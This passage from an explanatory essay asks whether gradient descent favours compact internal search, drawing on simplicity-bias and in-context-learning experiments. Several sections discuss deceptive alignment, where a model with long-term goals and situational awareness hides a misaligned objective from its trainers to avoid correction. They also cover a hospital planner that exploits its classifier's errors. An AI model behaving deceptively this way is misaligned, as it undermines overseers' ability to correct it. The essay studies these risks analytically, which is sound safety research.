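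They also give a reason to doubt that recursion saves as much in a transformer. Information moves only upwards through the layers, and the layers don't share parameters. If a network needs the same S-bit subroutine three times during one forward pass, it has to learn three copies in different places, which takes about 3S bits instead of S. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it runs the same parameters repeatedly. A transformer that writes out its intermediate steps also avoids it, to the extent that it makes its recursive calls in the text, because it runs the same parameters again for every word.

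### What Vendrov conceded

In the original post, Vendrov had already limited the objection to internal search, rather than internal optimization in general. Vendrov allowed that gradient descent might select for controllers that work like elaborate thermostats and behave as if they had goals. Vendrov also made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Without shortcuts, search carries little or no penalty, and simplicity bias could be decisive.

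That exception fits the contrast between mazes and line-fitting. Least squares has a direct formula, so a short procedure can fit a line without search. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the route through an arbitrary maze, and every general method explores the maze in some way. Varied training would then favour search most strongly on problems that have easily checked solutions but no short direct method.

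In reply to Wentworth, Vendrov accepted relaxation as a strong reason to expect internal optimizers that resemble A*, but accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks. Vendrov still held that the compression argument was wrong for networks as people then trained them, because gradient descent does not select for short descriptions. So Vendrov came to expect more search than before, despite the computation it requires, for a reason that doesn't depend on compression.

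### Would the search have a goal?

Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. In a footnote, they assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

Another exchange in 2022 concerned this assumption. Wentworth had proposed making AI systems safe by finding the search process inside a trained network and giving it a target that people had chosen. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked which of two designs Wentworth had in mind.

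In one design, search is a subroutine that receives a different goal each time. The system works out a useful subgoal, turns it into a problem specification, passes this to an algorithm like A*, carries out the resulting plan and moves on to the next subgoal.

In the other design, the whole system is a search process with one fixed goal. Its parameters contain a way to describe the state of the world, a set of possible actions, a way to predict each action's effects, and a goal function that scores plans. At every step, the system searches for the plan with the best score and performs its first action. Shah had taken "mesa-optimizer" to mean this design, because it was unclear what objective a system with a search subroutine would have.

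Shah doubted that training would produce a general-purpose search in the fixed-goal design. If the goal never changes, gradient descent can build in heuristics that work for that goal alone, and the ability to pursue other goals is wasted. Wentworth answered that the subroutine design was roughly the right picture, but that the system would probably not use A* itself. It would generate its heuristics inside the search or take them from a shared library, and produce many of its subgoals by recursion. Wentworth proposed replacing only the target of the outermost call, which starts all the others, and leaving the search free to set its own subgoals.

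Shah found this design plausible and said that recursion was the main thing missing from the original objection. Shah still expected trained systems to be more closely tuned to their training domains, and search to play only a minor role.

Recursion supports the subroutine design because it requires the target to be an input. If a system planning a route to Seattle first needs a way to Sacramento, it has to run the same search with Sacramento as the target. Recursion therefore makes the search compact and also keeps any particular goal out of it. A lasting goal would have to be in whatever makes the outermost call, and Wentworth says little about what that is.

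The outermost call could get its goal in several ways. The network could read the goal from its input, as the maze solver reads the exit from the map, apply different rules in different situations, or store one goal and pursue it everywhere. If the training tasks have different goals and the input states them, the shortest arrangement is probably to read the goal, since storing one would take extra bits without improving performance. Storing a goal makes more sense when every task rewards the same thing. Even then, a stored rule such as "go to the green arrow" can be wrong without giving the network a goal that lasts beyond the task. The rule gives the search a bad target in each maze, but that target has no effect after the maze ends.

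Hubinger and colleagues' footnote also raises the question of whether an explicit objective would explain a system's behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) describes a hospital system that asks a language model for N treatment plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is search with an explicit objective, but with a small N, the plans mostly reflect what the language model tends to propose. With a very large N, Belrose and Pope expect plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect the system to hack its own server or blackmail the hospital, because the classifier never learned to give such plans extreme scores.

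Belrose and Pope also argue that a separate "goal slot" is inefficient, because the network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it. Shah's objection to the fixed-goal design is similar. Wentworth's point about recursion partly answers this argument, since a system that solves subproblems does need to pursue other goals. Joe Carlsmith disputed Belrose and Pope's broader view that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. People buy a flight to New York because they want to go there and can represent both the aim and how the flight serves it, and a model could plan in the same way. The hospital example shows that an internal objective can fail to produce coherent behaviour, but not that it always will.

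### From an optimizer to deceptive alignment

Even if training produces a network with a search and a stored objective, the network could fail any of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment. In their account, a model whose objective covers only the current episode has no reason to protect that objective from modification, so it pursues the objective openly and training corrects it. A model with no information about what training selects for has no reason to put off pursuing its objective. A model that expects the threat of modification to last forever gains nothing by waiting.

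Of the three conditions, compression contributes most to the one about knowing what training selects for. If varied tasks push a network towards an accurate model of its environment, that model might include facts about its own training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks and could work out its own situation from the data it receives on current AI. But the pressure to learn such facts depends on how useful they are. Because general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), a follow-up to the theorem about world models, gives guarantees only for the parts of the environment where an agent performs well. So an agent can be competent at mazes and chess without having an accurate model of gradient descent.

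A lasting objective is harder to derive from compression. The path-finder's objective is complete when it reaches the exit, and nothing in the comparison between a 4,000-bit procedure and a table of routes implies that the objective would extend to which mazes come next. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what would encourage objectives that reach beyond an episode, and consider such objectives most plausible where the training setup encourages them, for example because actions have permanent consequences.

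David Wheaton argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment has a less than 1% chance of emerging by default in transformative AI. According to Wheaton, the model must pursue goals that extend far into the future, understand what its trainers want, and have *situational awareness*, which means knowing that it is a model in training and that its actions affect how training changes it.

Wheaton's argument rests partly on gradient descent taking small steps. Deception helps a model only if it has a long-term goal and knows it is in training, so a small increase in one does nothing if the other is absent. Suppose, as a simplification, that the benefit of deception is h × s, where h is how far ahead the model's goals extend and s is its awareness of being in training. The slope with respect to h is s, and the slope with respect to s is h, so when both are zero, the benefit of deception doesn't push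 training to increase either one. Wheaton adds that pre-training on text scores each word separately, which gives a model no reason to accept a worse prediction now for a better one later.

This reasoning covers only pressure that comes from the benefits of deception. A model could acquire a long horizon because developers reward it for completing long projects, and situational awareness because it is useful at work. Wheaton expects developers to train long-term goals deliberately, so the case depends more on whether the model develops those goals before or after it understands what its trainers want. A pre-trained model already understands much of what people mean by following directions and behaving ethically. If this understanding comes first, training can direct the model's goals toward what it already understands. Its understanding may be flawed, but the model then believes it is doing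 what its trainers want, so it has nothing to hide and its mistakes remain open to correction. The danger arises when the model already has a different lasting goal by the time it learns what its trainers want.

Hubinger has argued for a higher probability by counting possible objectives. Belrose and Pope had attacked such arguments with a parody about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and almost every function that gives the right answers on 992 training problems gives wrong answers elsewhere. Counting would therefore predict that networks can't learn to add, but in practice they do.

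Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted programs, with shorter programs weighing more. A short rule for addition leaves most of a long string of bits free to take any value, while a program that memorizes has to use those bits for its answers. Counted this way, the short rule wins, as it does in the compression argument. Hubinger then applied the method to a network made of a world model, a search procedure and an objective. The world model and the search take the same number of bits whether the network is aligned or deceptive, so only the objective matters. Let a be the number of bits needed for the simplest aligned objective, and l the number needed to make an objective long-term, whatever else it is about. Almost any long-term objective gives the model a reason to deceive, so the details don't have to be specified. Deceptive networks as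 a group are then

2^(a − l)

times as likely as aligned ones. With invented values of 30 for a and 20 for l, this is a factor of 1,024. It stays the same even if any one deceptive objective takes 45 bits in full and is therefore less likely than the aligned one.

The calculation assumes a network that already has a search procedure and an objective of its own, which is what the compression argument is supposed to establish. Carlsmith made a similar point about the report that Belrose and Pope were criticizing. Its arguments about scheming assume a goal-directed model trained on diverse, long-horizon tasks and concern which goal that model has.

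Given such a network, much depends on whether l is smaller than a. Hubinger acknowledged that critics could contest this, and Wheaton's argument gives a reason to. If a network already has a concept of what its trainers want, an aligned objective may need little more than a pointer to that concept, so a could be very small. The same holds for a search subroutine that takes its goal from the user's instructions. Hubinger thinks a is more likely to be larger than even the full length of the simplest deceptive objective. The compression argument can't show which view is right, because search is shorter than a table of answers by the same amount whichever objective the network has, apart from the few bits that specify the objective.

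## Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

Vendrov's main objection to the compression argument was that gradient descent doesn't select for short descriptions. Hubinger had taken nearly the opposite view in the 2019 post *Inductive biases stick around*, which describes mesa-optimizers as "simple, compressed policies" and argues that simplicity will still matter as networks grow. The post assumes that gradient descent's biases amount roughly to a bias toward simplicity. A reader replied that people should stop using the word "simple" in this debate because it can mean either that a function is smooth or that it has a short description, and the reader knew of no argument that the two go together.

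### Four measures of simplicity

A function is smooth if small changes in its input produce only small changes in its output. One measure of smoothness is *total variation*, which adds up all the rises and falls in the output as the input moves across its range. The reader showed how this differs from description length using a random walk and a tall square wave. Suppose the walk goes up or down by 1 at each of 1,000 steps, depending on a coin toss. Its total variation is only 1,000, but a typical walk has no shorter description than the list of tosses, which takes about 1,000 bits. A square wave that jumps between −100 and 100 at every tenth step has a total variation of 20,000 over the same 1,000 steps, but a single line of code describes it.

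The maze path-finder is more like the square wave. Closing one gap in a wall may shift the shortest route to the opposite side of the maze and change every move in it. A preference for smooth functions could therefore count against search, even though the search procedure is short.

A different measure is the size of the network's weights, the parameters that multiply signals as they pass through. Developers often add an L2 penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared weights, to the training objective. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) explain why small weights need not have short descriptions. They write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 becomes 1/10 and 0.02234 becomes 1,117/50,000. The second weight has an L2 penalty about 20 times lower, but its numerator and denominator take 27 binary digits, compared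 with 5 for the first. In principle, a single weight with enough decimal places could store an entire collection of texts. Conversely, rounding every weight to a coarse grid shortens the network's description without making its function smoother.

The remaining measure is *parameter volume*, the share of all possible parameter settings that produce a given behaviour. It matters most here because it offers a reason training might favour short descriptions even if nobody designed it to.

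### The parameter-volume argument

Suppose a network has 20 parameters, each of which is a switch that can be on or off. That makes about a million settings. One policy appears whenever 8 particular switches are in the right position, wherever the other 12 are. Another policy needs 15 switches in the right position. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first policy leaves 12 switches free, so 2¹² = 4,096 settings produce it. The second leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings produce it.
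2. Someone who picks a setting at random is therefore 128 times as likely to get the first policy.
3. If both policies fit the training data, discarding all the settings that don't fit leaves this ratio unchanged.
4. If gradient descent finds policies roughly in proportion to the number of settings that produce them, it will usually find the first one.

A policy that fixes k switches takes up 2^(−k) of the space, so each extra switch it needs halves its chances. Hubinger applied the same penalty when counting programs, with program length in place of k, and Wentworth used similar reasoning to argue that training favours compact policies.

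Step 4 is a claim about how training behaves, and it could be false. The argument also works only if k tracks the length of the shortest program for the policy, and whether it does depends on how the network turns parameters into behaviour. If long programs left more switches free in some network, the same four steps would favour long programs.

### Small weights and free directions

Real training often penalises large weights but never directly penalises fixed ones, so it might select networks whose weights have a small norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The reader who disputed Hubinger's post pointed out that an L2 penalty makes a model smoother without shortening its description. If training selects only for small norm, the compression argument loses its second premise, unless norm and description length are linked, as *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*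 proposes.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a reply. It extends the count of free switches to parameters that vary continuously. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss, or error on the training objective, is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. (In some cases a logarithmic factor also appears.) If the loss is u² + v², both parameters have to be right. The good settings then fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only u², and v can be anything from −1 to 1, the good settings fill a strip of area 4√ε, so λ is ½. With ε at 0.0001, the strip is about 127 times as large as the disc.

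Each parameter that has to be exactly right adds ½ to λ, so 2λ works as a count of effective parameters. The count can be fractional. For example, if the loss is u⁴, then u only has to be roughly right, λ is ¼, and u counts as half a parameter.

This count doesn't depend on the size of the weights. For example, a network might multiply its input by a, replace negative results with zero, and multiply the result by b. If a and b are both 1, the squared weights add up to 2. If a = 10 and b = 0.1, they add up to about 100, but the network computes the same function and λ is the same. Small norms and free directions are therefore separate properties, and training could favor both.

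*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes the theorem that makes λ important. As the amount of data grows without limit, settings with a low coefficient come to dominate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each setting given the data. This holds under weak assumptions about how probable the settings were beforehand. To leading order, the cost of a solution in bits is

nL + λ log₂ n,

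where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss per example in bits. This resembles the two-part sum from Marty and colleagues, with λ log₂ n in place of the description length of the model.

For instance, with a million examples, complexity adds about 200 bits to the total for a solution with λ = 10 and about 2,000 bits for one with λ = 100. If the second solution predicts each example better by 0.001 bits, it saves only 1,000 bits, so the simpler solution has the lower total. With ten million examples, it saves 10,000 bits while the gap in complexity is only about 2,100 bits, so the more complex solution has the lower total.

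The reply from singular learning theory falls short of what the compression argument needs, for two reasons. The theorem describes the Bayesian posterior, which gradient descent does not sample from. The coefficient also counts parameters in a particular network rather than characters in a program. A program that runs a loop 50 times is about as long as one that runs it twice, but a network that needs a copy of the loop for every pass must fix far more parameters to run it 50 times. A fast procedure can therefore be simpler by this measure than a slow one with a shorter program.

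### What random networks compute

Researchers can measure whether simple functions fill more of parameter space. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits fully describes each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the type of compression used in zip files, could shrink its string. They then drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which functions came out.

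The probability that the random network produced a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels this decline, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. By contrast, a function picked at random from the full list would almost always be complex.

The cancellation has to be nearly exact. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Widening the spread of the random weights weakens the bias in a similar way. The researchers trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested both on the other 64. The weakly biased network made many more errors when the target function was simple, and both did poorly when it was very complex.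 Even the weakly biased network was about 10²⁵ times as likely to produce one of the simplest functions as an average one, but the complex functions outnumbered the simple ones by an even larger factor.

The experiment also supports step 4 of the volume argument. Mingard and colleagues predicted how often training would arrive at functions of each complexity, using the random samples and the fit to the data but no information about gradient descent. The predictions matched the main features of the results from 1,000 training runs. They regard this as a first approximation, because gradient descent may add further biases.

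The weakness of this evidence for the compression argument is that it measures complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but they contain no useful repetition, so they would score about as complex as coin tosses. The behaviour that varied tasks require may well score as complex too, even if the search procedure that produces it is short. The study therefore shows a bias towards behaviour that looks simple, while the compression argument concerns tasks that no such behaviour would solve.

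### Where the bias comes from

The bias seems to come largely from the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. It computed each network's output on a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output fluctuated, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compressed. The three measures agreed closely. Gaps like the one between the random walk and the square wave are therefore real but uncommon among the functions that untrained networks compute.

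The most important influence was the *activation function*, the operation that each unit applies to its input. Most modern networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoothed version of it. Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. Networks with other activation functions, such as sine waves, became much more complex as depth and weights increased. The researchers also built a network with no preference for slow or rapid fluctuations, whose output looked like white noise when its weights were random. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless on new data.

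One of their tests varies smoothness while holding description length fixed. The network receives several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and has to judge whether the remainder, when their sum is divided by M, falls in the lower half of the possible range. The program is equally short whether M is 10, 7 or 4, but a smaller M makes the correct answer switch more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned the task with M = 10. With M = 7 or 4, they reached perfect accuracy in training but failed on new examples. Networks with some other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted a multiplier that controls the preferred complexity. The standard design therefore failed to learn short rules with abrupt outputs, which designs with a weaker preference for smoothness could learn.

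A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), examined how often the standard bias is harmful by adapting the activation function to each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed the function's shape to improve results on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting functions were very close to the smoothed ReLUs already in use, and accuracy improved little. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split data with a series of yes/no questions. Networks with adapted activation functions closed the gap by computing functions with higher total variation.

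The same study trained networks on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, they did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. The choice between digit and photograph is like the one between birds' bodies and water backgrounds in the example from Marty and colleagues. Here, changing the activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, even though the data stayed the same.

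Whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from ReLUs matters little to the compression argument, as long as training produces short procedures. But a bias that depends on the activation function can't be a general preference for short programs, because replacing ReLUs with sine waves doesn't change the length of a program in a fixed language.

### What next-token training compresses

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) argues that this objective rewards compression in a precise sense. The paper studies *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts to a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

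They compare the training objective to *prequential coding*, a way of compressing a dataset one item at a time. Before each item, a learner forms a model from all the items so far and uses it to encode the next one. For items d₁, d₂ and so on, the total is

total bits = Σ −log₂ p(dᵢ₊₁ | model formed from d₁ … dᵢ).

Suppose a task consists of ten yes/no answers that follow a rule. A learner that works out the rule after two answers needs 1 bit to encode each of those and almost nothing for the other eight, while a learner that never finds the rule needs 10 bits. Learners that settle quickly on a simple, correct model therefore get short codes. The formula for code length is identical to the formula for total next-token loss, so training on that loss over many tasks selects for such learners.

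The researchers trained the same network in two ways to isolate the effect. The first version had to predict the answer to a new question, while the second had to reproduce the answer to a question already in its input. With many examples in the input, the two versions did equally well on new questions. With few examples, the first version did better on every task, by a wider margin on harder ones. Given 15 noisy points, the second version fitted needlessly complicated curves that followed the noise, while the first drew curves closer to the true ones.

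The compression argument depends on what becomes simple, and here it is the model that the network infers from its input, which exists only in the network's temporary activity. The network's parameters act as the learner, and the next-token loss does not penalise their description length. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that a learner could get a short code by memorizing a dataset in its parameters, and they rely on training with many tasks to prevent this. For future work, they suggest adding another level of training to minimise the learner's complexity.

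So, as the delegation argument concludes, next-token training on varied tasks rewards a network for acquiring a general method of inference, and this would be true even if the method took up billions of parameters. But the method may not extend to every task. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse than small networks trained on that game, and worse than a baseline that used only how often each answer had appeared.

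### Does training keep a compact solution?

Abudy and colleagues tested gradient descent's preference more directly, by starting it at a compact solution and checking whether it stayed there. They used small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in artificial languages. One language consists of strings such as "aaabbb", with equal numbers of a's and b's. Another adds the same number of c's, and a third consists of properly matched brackets. For each language, they started from a network whose weights were simple fractions and whose predictions matched the correct probabilities almost exactly. They then ran gradient descent for 1,000 passes through the data, with or without a penalty on the size of the weights.

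| Language | Weight code at start (bits) | After training, no penalty | After training, L2 penalty | Test loss above optimum: start | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 274 | 5,524 | 5,610 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 599 | 20,043 | 19,909 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Matched brackets | 148 | 4,876 | 4,874 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Ordinary training moved away from the compact solution in every case, and the code for the weights became 20 to 33 times as long. A finite sample of strings never has exactly the same frequencies as the language it comes from, so small changes to the weights can always improve the fit to the sample a little. Ordinary training doesn't penalize a change from 1/10 to 0.10037, even though it makes the fraction much longer. Adding an L2 penalty left the code about as long and made predictions on new strings worse.

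Without a penalty, the networks' loss on new strings barely changed, so they were probably still counting symbols in much the same way, with untidier numbers, rather than memorizing. Hubinger anticipated this problem in a 2019 post, where he suspected that a trained network's weights contain a lot of noise and that only its "essential complexity" would be low. Parameter volume handles this case better than code length does, because it doesn't count digits that have no effect on the output. The experiment therefore rules out a preference for short weight codes, but not one for short procedures.

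The researchers also trained networks explicitly for short codes, by adding the number of bits needed to describe each network to its prediction loss. Gradient descent can't minimise this total, because the code length jumps up and down as a weight changes, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. For one language, made up of nested sums such as "((1+1)+1)", the network shrank from 967 bits to 431 and its test loss stayed within 0.4% of the optimum. When the same algorithm used a penalty on weight size instead, or no penalty at all, the networks grew. These were single runs on small networks, but they show that compact solutions existed and that an objective that counted bits would keep them.

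### Can small steps reach a short program?

Even if a short program fills a large volume, gradient descent has to reach it through small changes that each reduce the loss. For example, a rule that answers yes when an odd number of 20 switches are on takes one line of code. But a network that tracks only 19 of the switches does no better than guessing, so its score gives no sign that it is close. Teney and colleagues mention rules of this kind as a known difficulty for standard networks.

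A search procedure could present the same difficulty, because the part that proposes candidates is of little use without the part that evaluates them, and vice versa. Loops add to the problem in any network that needs a separate copy of the repeated step for each round. A comment on *Inductive biases stick around* notes that gradient descent adjusts each copy independently, so the network has to learn the same step separately for each round.

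Some loops are easier to learn in stages than others, though. The transformer that Lutz and colleagues studied did learn an iterative method, and each additional step of such a method can make the answer more accurate. Path-finding may also be learnable in stages. A network that numbers only the squares within five steps of the entrance can solve mazes with a nearby exit, and each further layer of numbering lets it solve a few more. Training on mazes of many sizes would then reward every stage. In that case, varied tasks would favour search because they make it easier to learn, whether or not it has the shortest description.

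The best-documented case of training that moves from memorization to a compact procedure is a small transformer learning addition on a clock face with 113 positions. Zach Furman's 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts how the network, trained on 30% of the possible sums, first memorized their answers, about 3,800 in all, or some 26,000 bits. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed at chance until, after much more training, it rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then the network had developed a trigonometric method that placed each number at an angle on a circle, combined the angles, and chose the answer that matched best.

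The memorized answers already fitted the training data almost perfectly, so something other than training accuracy must have favoured the method. Furman suggests it could be simplicity, but accepts that such cases don't establish a consistent bias towards it. The delay also depends on the network's design. On a similar task with 27 positions, Teney and colleagues found that networks with an adapted activation function learned the general solution about ten times as fast as ReLU networks.

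Gradient descent might still favour heuristics, even though evolution favoured general mechanisms, because the two select changes differently. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on how well an animal does over its whole life, so a general ability to learn gains a further advantage each time the animal uses it. Gradient descent computes the change to every parameter that would improve the answer to each example, then averages those changes over many examples. A change that would help a little in thousands of situations, but isn't the best change for any of them, may lose out to changes that fit particular examples.

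This is a conjecture, and the averaging weakens it, because changes that help with many examples add up while conflicting ones cancel out. Random mutation and selection don't guarantee compactness either. In the genetic algorithm that Abudy and colleagues used, the network for matched brackets started at 113 bits. It stayed at 113 when the objective counted bits, but grew to 1,140 with an L2 penalty. But each population evolved on only one language, so the experiment doesn't test what selection over a lifetime of varied tasks would do.

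### The kind of simplicity that would favour search

The compression argument requires training to favour short procedures even when their outputs are irregular, because tasks like maze-solving require irregular outputs. Experiments have only demonstrated a preference for smooth or repetitive outputs. The two preferences often coincide, but they conflicted in the remainder task, and standard networks favoured smooth outputs.

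Parameter volume is the most promising link between them. A network that uses one procedure for every maze plausibly fixes fewer parameters than one that stores every route, and the clock-face network shows that training can replace stored answers with a procedure. But volume reflects the length of a procedure as implemented in the network, which can be much greater than its length as a program. If a network needed a separate copy of the 4,000-bit path-finder in each of 50 layers, the total length would be 200,000 bits, and the break-even with a table of routes would rise from 20 mazes to 1,000. If wall-following needed no such copies, the break-even with wall-following plus stored exceptions would rise from 160 mazes to nearly 10,000. More variety would still favour search eventually, but over a much wider range of training sets the simplest network would follow a crude rule and store the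 exceptions.

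## What happens when the number of training tasks is raised?

Researchers can test directly whether training on more tasks produces general methods, by training the same network on few tasks or many and checking which kind of solution it learns. Most of these experiments use in-context learning, so the network has to work out each task from examples in its input. The tasks are simple enough that researchers can write down the best solution that memorizes the training tasks and the best general solution, then compare the network's answers with both.

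### A threshold in regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict outputs from inputs. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. For each example, the researchers drew eight random inputs, multiplied each by its weight, and summed the results with some noise to get the output. The transformer received up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. The weights came from a fixed pool of tasks, but the inputs and noise were new every time, so the transformer could memorize the tasks but not the examples.

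A *memorizing predictor* assumes that every problem is one of the tasks in the training pool. It checks how well each stored task fits the examples so far and averages the stored weights accordingly. A *generalizing predictor* assumes only that the task comes from the same wide distribution as the pool. For this problem it is ridge regression,

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which is the least-squares formula from earlier with one addition. The term σ²I, the noise variance times the identity matrix, pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

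Suppose that tasks have a single weight, the pool contains only the weights 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. The first example has an input of 1 and an output of 2.2. This output is about five times as likely with a weight of 3 as with a weight of 1, so the memorizing predictor estimates 2.66. Ridge regression estimates 1.76. If the true weight is 3, the memorizing predictor's estimate is better. But suppose the task is new, with a weight of 2.2, and nine more examples with the same input also give outputs of about 2.2. The memorizing predictor's estimate is then almost exactly 3, while ridge regression estimates 2.15.

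The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks, so the training objective always favours it. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training examples per task brought them closer to memorizing, while above it more examples brought them closer to ridge regression. Above the threshold, they also solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

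Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformers were still memorizing, but too imprecisely to tell thousands of tasks apart. They compared the transformers with a blurred memorizing predictor, which replaces each stored task with a cloud of similar ones. The transformers outperformed it on new tasks even when it used the amount of blur that worked best. The threshold also rose only in proportion to the number of weights per task, to roughly 32,000 tasks for 16 weights and 65,000 for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole range of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the transformers can't have succeeded just by storing a close match for every new task.

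### The same two solutions in three settings

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers move between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor in three settings.

| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The type of the next ball from an urn | Works out which training urns could have produced the balls so far | Counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count and takes proportions |
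| Linear regression | The output for a new input | Averages the stored tasks according to how well they fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of an item that resembles one earlier in the input | Finds the item among those stored in training and ignores the other examples | Copies the labels of the most similar items in the input |

For example, suppose the urn setting has eight types of ball and four of the first ten balls drawn are red. The generalizing predictor gives the next ball a 5 in 18 chance of being red, regardless of which urns it was trained on.

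The researchers trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, mostly for 100,000 steps, and compared their predictions with both predictors throughout training. For a fixed amount of training, raising the number of tasks moved the networks from memorizing to generalizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, however, the networks generalized first and then memorized as training continued, a pattern called *transient generalization*.

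### A formula for which solution wins

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects with one formula, which gives the log-odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one:

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

N here is the number of training steps and D, the *task diversity*, is the number of distinct training tasks. (In the earlier formulas, N counted the tasks themselves.) The other symbols are:

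- η is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is positive when the memorizing predictor is more likely and negative when the generalizing one is.
- ΔL(D) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.
- γN^(1−α) is the amount of evidence the network has effectively used after N steps. The exponent α allows for diminishing returns from training, and γ converts steps into units of evidence.
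- ΔK(D)^β stands for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors in bits. Despite the notation, each length is raised to the power β before the subtraction. A smaller β makes complexity matter less.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before training, a predictor with a description length of K bits has a weight of 2^(−K^β), so longer predictors start with less weight. Each unit of evidence then multiplies the weight by e^(−L), where L is the predictor's average loss. The logarithm of the ratio of two predictors' weights therefore has one term for loss and one for complexity. The factor N^(1−α) comes from the observation that a network's loss usually falls towards its final value as 1/N^α. Adding up 1/n^α over the first N steps gives a total that grows as N^(1−α).

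To turn the log-odds into a prediction, the model gives the memorizing predictor a share of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

and the generalizing predictor the rest. When η is 0, the prediction is an equal mixture of the two. When η is 3, it is 95% memorizing.

To estimate the two description lengths, the researchers wrote each predictor as Python code, added any data it needed, such as the contents of every training urn, and compressed the result with four standard programs. They used the size of the smallest file as the estimate. The memorizing predictor's file grows with D because it must include every task.

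Only α, β and γ remain to be fitted to the transformers' behaviour. The researchers fitted them for 72 maps, using 80% of the combinations of N and D and keeping the rest for testing. Each map covers 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks under one set of conditions, such as a particular network width and input length. In regression, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs on average (mean R² of 0.97). In classification it agreed with the transformers 92% of the time on average, and in the urn setting the mean rank correlation was 0.97. An earlier method fitted a separate mixture for every combination of N and D, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of the maps.

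The formula doesn't cover the start of training. It gives the simpler predictor nearly all the weight when N is small, which would imply that an untrained network already generalizes. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only after a mixture of the two predictors starts to describe the network well.

### General first, memorized later

The crossover from generalizing to memorizing comes when the two terms are equal, so that η is 0:

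γ(N*)^(1−α)ΔL = ΔK^β.

Dividing by γΔL and raising both sides to the power 1/(1−α) gives the number of steps at the crossover:

N* = [ΔK^β/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, the outer exponent is 2. With invented values of 1 for γ, 0.1 for ΔL and 20 for the complexity term, the fraction is 200 and the crossover comes at 40,000 steps. Doubling the complexity term to 40 quadruples the crossover to 160,000 steps. Adding tasks also brings the two predictors' losses closer together, because a larger pool more closely resembles the distribution it came from. If ΔL halves as well, the crossover moves to 640,000 steps.

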